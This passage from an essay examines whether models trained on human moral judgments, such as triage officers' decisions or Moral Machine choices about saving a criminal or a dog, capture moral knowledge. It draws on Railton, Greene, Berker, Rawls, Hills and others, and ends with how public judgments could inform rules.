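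Researchers need the officers' own answers even for the first two tests, because people sometimes change their verdicts too. If officers change their verdict on 10% of reworded cases, a model that changes on 10% is doing no worse than they are, but one that changes on 25% is reacting to the wording. The officers' answers also prevent researchers from deciding for themselves what is irrelevant. A researcher might assume that a patient's job makes no difference and then find that officers give priority to nurses.

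For relevant changes, the size of the response matters as well as its direction. If swapping the prognoses changes 70% of officers' verdicts and only 15% of the model's, the model has learned that prognosis matters but not how much. Testers can also check the reasons the model gives. If it cites the better prognosis, they can remove that advantage and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason may not have produced it, or another reason may have been sufficient on its own. Removing both reasons at once would help to distinguish these possibilities.

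New cases may be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that the model had memorised the published cases. Suppose the model matches the officers' majority verdict on 90% of published cases and 78% of new ones. If the officers agree with one another equally often on both sets, the new cases are probably not harder, and memorisation becomes a more likely explanation for the gap. The hospital would also have to keep the new cases private, including from any chatbot whose developer trains on users' conversations.

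## Deciding whether what was learned is moral knowledge

A model that passed all four tests would judge much as the triage officers do, and it would reproduce any prejudice they have. Passing the tests therefore would not settle whether the model had captured moral knowledge.

A good case to work through is the finding by Agrawal and colleagues that fewer people would save a criminal than a homeless man when the alternative was a dog (65% against 88%). People may have noticed something morally important about criminals, or they may be prejudiced against them. They may also have relied on the word "criminal" only because the task told them almost nothing else. New experiments could help to separate these explanations:

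| Change to the dilemma | Possible result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the option of ignoring who the human is | Most people take it | The task |
| Describe the human in a paragraph that mentions the conviction | The gap almost disappears | The task |
| Say that the sentence ended twenty years ago | The gap stays the same | Prejudice against the label |
| Name the crime | The gap is wide for murder and absent for tax fraud | A judgment about danger or desert |

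The last result would still not show that people had an insight. Someone who thinks that murderers forfeit some protection would call it an insight, while someone who thinks that every life counts equally in an emergency would call it a bias. Experiments can rule out effects of the task, but deciding whether what remains is insight or bias takes a moral argument.

### Intuitions as evidence

Philosophers call a judgment an intuition if it seems right without being inferred from anything else. Intuitionists treat such judgments as evidence about what is right. Cameron (2014) defends a moderate version of this view, in which moral knowledge must rest partly on intuitions but any of them may be mistaken. Even philosophers who reach surprising conclusions often start from an intuition. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that Peter Singer's argument that people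 should give far more to famine relief relies on the claim that a passer-by ought to save a drowning child even if it means muddying a suit.

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) explains why intuitions might deserve this trust. People learn from experience what actions lead to and how good or bad the results are. An intuition is the conscious output of that learning.

Railton illustrates this with informal polls of about forty ethics students. In one trolley case, a person beckons to a large man, who steps onto the track and dies, stopping the trolley and saving five workers. In another, a person waves five workers off the track, but a sixth sees the wave, steps in front of the trolley and dies. The gestures are nearly identical, yet 87% of students said the person should wave and only 42% said the person should beckon. If a friend had beckoned, 79% said they would trust the friend less and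 nobody said they would trust the friend more. If the friend had waved, 13% would trust the friend less and 20% would trust the friend more.

Railton suggests that the students were responding to what each act reveals about the person who does it. He cites studies in which people willing to push the man off the footbridge scored higher on a psychopathy scale. The polls are weak evidence because the students saw one another's answers, though the pattern of verdicts was similar from year to year. If Railton is right, a learned weight could reflect insight that nobody had put into words, but that insight might concern whom to trust rather than which act is right. A researcher would need to ask about the two separately.

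Prejudice can come from the same kind of learning. Railton notes that children absorb their society's hierarchy from the people and situations they meet, and that members of a stigmatised group often share the negative stereotypes about it. So if people with criminal convictions also protected criminals less, their agreement would not show that the judgment was sound. Railton thinks people can unlearn such prejudice through a different sample of experience, especially by working with members of the group towards a shared goal. A researcher could randomly assign some people to work alongside former prisoners. If they then protected criminals more, the original judgment had probably come partly from a skewed sample of experience.

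In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, a reply to an earlier paper by Railton, Greene (2017) sets two conditions for a good intuition. The cases someone learned from must represent the cases they now face, and the feedback must reflect their actual values. Greene describes a rat that learned to press a lever for food and sometimes keeps pressing when it is no longer hungry, a habit that made sense during training but is now useless. Greene and Railton agree on these conditions. They differ mainly in emphasis, because Greene is more interested in moral controversies, where people's intuitions conflict and communities often reward their members for sharing the local view.

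Some weights in a model meet these conditions better than others. Triage officers see which patients recover, so they get useful feedback on their judgments of prognosis, but they get no comparable feedback on whether parents deserve priority. A weight learned from their decisions is therefore more likely to contain knowledge if it concerns prognosis than if it concerns dependents. The weight for criminals meets neither condition well, because most people have probably learned about criminals largely from news and films, and hardly anyone has had to choose between saving a criminal and saving a dog.

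### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is meant to discredit a judgment by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Peter Singer gives a well-known example in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). In Greene's early brain scans, areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered harms like pushing the man in front of the trolley than when they considered harms like diverting it. Singer argues that people evolved a strong reaction to pushing but none to pulling a lever because, for most of human evolution, they could kill only at close range. He thinks it doesn't matter morally that one way of killing is older than the other, and concludes that people should push the man too.

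Greene has since generalised the argument, as Lott (2016) explains in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* Greene argues that automatic reactions work well only on problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for. On unfamiliar problems, he says, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable, so people should depend more on conscious reasoning. One sign of an unfamiliar problem is that it arises from a recent cultural development, which would include self-driving cars. Dale (2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*. The notion is also hard to apply to self-driving cars, because the technology is new but people have long had to decide whether to rescue a person or an animal.

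In the most influential reply, Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs the argument that Greene and Singer need. Applied to the case of the criminal, it runs:

1. People's choices depend on whether the human is a criminal.
2. Whether the human is a criminal is morally irrelevant to who should be saved.
3. So people's choices depend on something morally irrelevant, and to that extent we should not trust them.

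An experiment or a fitted model can establish that choices depend on whether the person is a criminal. The claim that being a criminal is irrelevant is a moral judgment, and Berker argues that the case for discounting those choices rests entirely on it. Brain scans add no support, and neither does evolution, since people's capacities for weighing consequences and for mathematics evolved too. Greene's own example of capital juries has the same structure, in that juries respond to race, they should not, and so they sometimes decide badly. That argument convinces people because hardly anyone disputes that race is irrelevant to guilt, whereas people do dispute whether a criminal has a weaker claim to rescue.

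Berker also doubts that researchers have correctly identified what people respond to in trolley cases. The same doubt applies to a learned weight. If people read "criminal" as "dangerous", showing that a conviction is morally irrelevant isn't enough to discredit the weight on "criminal", because danger might be relevant.

Lott argues that the origin of a judgment never settles whether it is justified, and that people should probably give up a judgment if they can't find a good reason for it. This standard is too strict for tacit knowledge, which people may have without being able to state a reason. When an officer senses that a patient will do badly but can't say why, how the officer acquired that sense is some of the best evidence of whether it is justified. It deserves much more trust if it came from watching similar patients deteriorate than if it came from hearing colleagues complain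 about people who miss appointments.

A weight in a learned model may reveal an influence on moral judgments that nobody had noticed, but the size of the weight does not help show that the influence is improper.

### Letting judgments and principles correct each other

John Rawls proposed a method for such arguments, which he called reflective equilibrium. People start with their judgments about cases and with general principles. When the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the judgments and principles agree.

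The principle that every human has an equal claim to rescue conflicts with the 23-point gap between the homeless man and the criminal. We could keep the principle and reject the judgments behind the gap, or we could add an exception for people who have made themselves a danger to others. We can test the exception because it implies less protection for drunk drivers but not for tax fraudsters. If people protected drunk drivers as fully as anyone else, the exception would not explain their judgments about criminals, and they would have to look for another reason or give the judgments up.

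In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues propose a version of this method for machines. Researchers would write the principles as formulas or code, measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public, and compare the two on test cases. In one of their examples, an algorithm allocates kidneys partly by general health, which seems reasonable, but the researchers find from the data that it puts poorer patients at a disadvantage because they tend to have more illnesses. The researchers then adjust the algorithm, state the principle that the first version violated, and test again.

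Singer objects that reflective equilibrium treats moral judgments as if they were scientific data. A scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory is meant to say what people ought to do, and it might be right even if it contradicted every ordinary judgment. Many of those judgments may be left over from religious teaching that people no longer accept. Defenders reply that a "wide" reflective equilibrium can include arguments about where judgments come from, and Greene recommends a version that gives psychology a large role. Singer accepts this but says the method then becomes almost empty, since it allows any conclusion.

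The method may not produce a result, but it keeps readers from taking a weight straight from the data as a moral truth. It also raises a problem specific to pooled models, because reflection needs someone who holds the judgments and can revise them. The 23-point gap could arise if only 23% of people treated the criminal and the homeless man differently. The other 77% would have nothing to reconcile, even though the model gives everyone the same lower weight for criminals.

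### If moral facts depend on attitudes

So far we have asked whether a weight matches the moral truth. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers who test whether an AI system is ethical usually assume realism without defending it. If realism is false, a reader can infer different things from a model, depending on which view replaces realism.

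| View | What would make the lower weight for criminals a mistake |
|---|---|
| Realism | It conflicts with a moral fact, even if everyone accepts it |
| Constructivism | People would give it up after informed reflection on their other commitments |
| Simple relativism | The community does not in fact accept it |
| Error theory | No moral judgment is justified, so this one is no worse than the rest |

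Singer points out that Rawls's later constructivism may lead to different principles in societies that conceive of themselves differently, with no one set being the true one. On this view, data on judgments would matter more than they do for a realist, because people's attitudes would partly determine the right answer. But the relevant attitudes are those that survive reflection, and a visitor's quick answers on a website may not. Only simple relativism lets a reader infer what is right for a community almost directly from an accurate model of it, but it also implies that a prejudice everyone in the community shares cannot be a mistake.

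Richard Joyce argues that natural selection would have given people moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true, so none of them are justified. Sharon Street argues only that if values were independent of people's attitudes, as realists hold, people would not be justified in thinking that evolution had led them to the right ones. Berker rejects both arguments. Even if they succeed, they apply to all moral judgments alike, so they give no reason to distrust the judgment about criminals more than the judgment that humans matter more than dogs.

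LaCroix and Luccioni recommend speaking of values instead of ethics, which forces researchers to specify whose values they mean. This is good advice whichever of these views is correct. The experiment on criminals measured the values of about two thousand online workers, and that description is accurate whether or not realism is true.

### Lucky data and borrowed judgments

Suppose two hospitals, one with excellent officers and one with prejudiced ones, train identical models on their officers' decisions. The first model gives the right verdicts, but it would have learned the wrong ones just as readily from the other hospital's records. Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that such a model has true beliefs only by luck, and so lacks moral knowledge. Olson's example of bad luck is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users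 and was making offensive remarks within a day.

Olson proposes a test based on research into how children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers train a system on correct judgments, train it again with the judgments reversed, and then repeat the original questions. To pass, the system should change its answers about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but still answer that killing is wrong. Olson expects any system without built-in moral principles to fail.

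The test would detect a system that adopts whatever judgments it was last given, but a system could also pass because it resists any change. If its designers had built in the principle that criminals deserve less protection, it would keep that principle too. Olson acknowledges a related objection, that built-in principles rest only on the authority of whoever encoded them. Dependence on good teachers also doesn't always rule out knowledge. People are lucky to have had honest parents, but they can still know that lying is usually wrong. It is better to ask how easily the data could have been bad. A hospital that selected its officers carefully and audited their decisions depends less on luck than one that used whatever records it had.

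Olson cites the philosopher Alison Hills, but her main distinction is between moral knowledge and moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills imagines someone who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. She allows that this person may know it is wrong, but thinks they lack moral understanding, which involves grasping why it is wrong, explaining the reasons, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ. Hills thinks people should generally aim for understanding, because acting well requires acting for the right reasons.

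A model that copied correct verdicts might therefore give its users moral knowledge without having any moral understanding or giving them any. Changing the relevant facts of a case tests part of what Hills means by understanding, since a model that had learned only the verdicts would have no basis for changing them when the facts changed. But passing this test would not show that the model acts for moral reasons.

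Other philosophers think borrowed moral judgments are less of a problem. Paulina Sliwa defends taking moral advice from people who are better placed to judge, as people do on other subjects. David Enoch argues that refusing to defer to someone who is more likely to be right puts others at greater risk of being wronged. For example, a patient who needs a ventilator has more interest in a correct decision than in the officer's moral development.

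Enoch's argument applies to a learned model only if there is reason to think the model is more reliable than the person using it. Held-out accuracy can't provide that reason when it measures agreement with the same officers. The argument would fit better if a tired junior doctor at night consulted a model trained on verdicts that an experienced panel had reached after discussion. Even then, the hospital would owe the patient's family an explanation that did more than cite the model's output.

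### From public judgments to rules

The Moral Machine's creators wanted to inform the companies that design self-driving cars and the governments that regulate them. They did not propose that the cars should simply obey the majority, but they argued that agreement among ethicists would achieve little if the public disliked the result enough to refuse to use the cars.

The German commission's 2017 rules forbid weighing personal features such as age, sex, and physical or mental condition. They also put human life above animal life, and under them, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In the choice between a criminal and a dog, the rules would save the criminal, and so would 65% of the experiment's participants, a smaller majority than for other humans. A car that followed the majority would therefore make the same choice as one that followed the rules. The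 two approaches conflict over age, because most participants would spare the young.

LaCroix and Luccioni deny that any benchmark can establish whether a machine's decisions are morally correct, and their main example is the Moral Machine. Their criticism is strong against grading a car by how closely it matches the visitors' choices, but weaker against using the results only to learn what a particular group of people thinks, which is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend.

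There is a good case for consulting the public in this limited way. People affected by a rule have some claim to be heard, and without them engineers and committees decide, though their intuitions may be no better. Awad and colleagues add that public views might break a tie between ethical theories, or help a government foresee that people will reject a policy outright. Disagreement between the public and experts can also show where people lack information. Most people do not know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, and learning about it might bring their views on kidney allocation closer to those of experts.

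The case for leaving public judgment out is strongest where a rule exists to protect people from the majority. A ban on weighing personal features would offer little protection if a survey could overturn it. Criminals are an unpopular minority, and a vote on how much their lives count would mostly measure how unpopular they are. People may also give a published weight more authority than it deserves, because "0.6 of a person" looks like a measurement. And a rule for every car on the road affects how safe whole groups of people can feel, which survey respondents don't have to consider when they judge a single accident.

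These arguments apply to different decisions. Public judgment is a reasonable guide when several policies are morally acceptable, but a poor one when the question is whether a group has equal standing. People disagree about which decisions are of which kind. Awad and colleagues note that the public and policymakers have also disagreed about who should have had priority for vaccines and ventilators during the Covid pandemic. Age can indicate how much a hospital patient would benefit from treatment, but it has no comparable medical relevance on a road.

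Awad and colleagues describe a compromise that researchers have tried for allocating kidneys. The researchers ask the public which features should count and which, such as race, should not. They then learn weights only for the features that should count, and adjust those weights towards what unbiased people would choose. If the public said that a criminal record should not affect who gets rescued, the model would never receive it. The record could still influence the model indirectly through features associated with it, as poverty did through general health in the kidney example. Somebody also has to decide what an unbiased person would choose, which takes the same kind of moral judgment as deciding that a criminal record is irrelevant. A hospital that adjusts its model this way should publish the original weights, the adjusted weights and its reasons for each change, so that patients and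 officers can challenge them.
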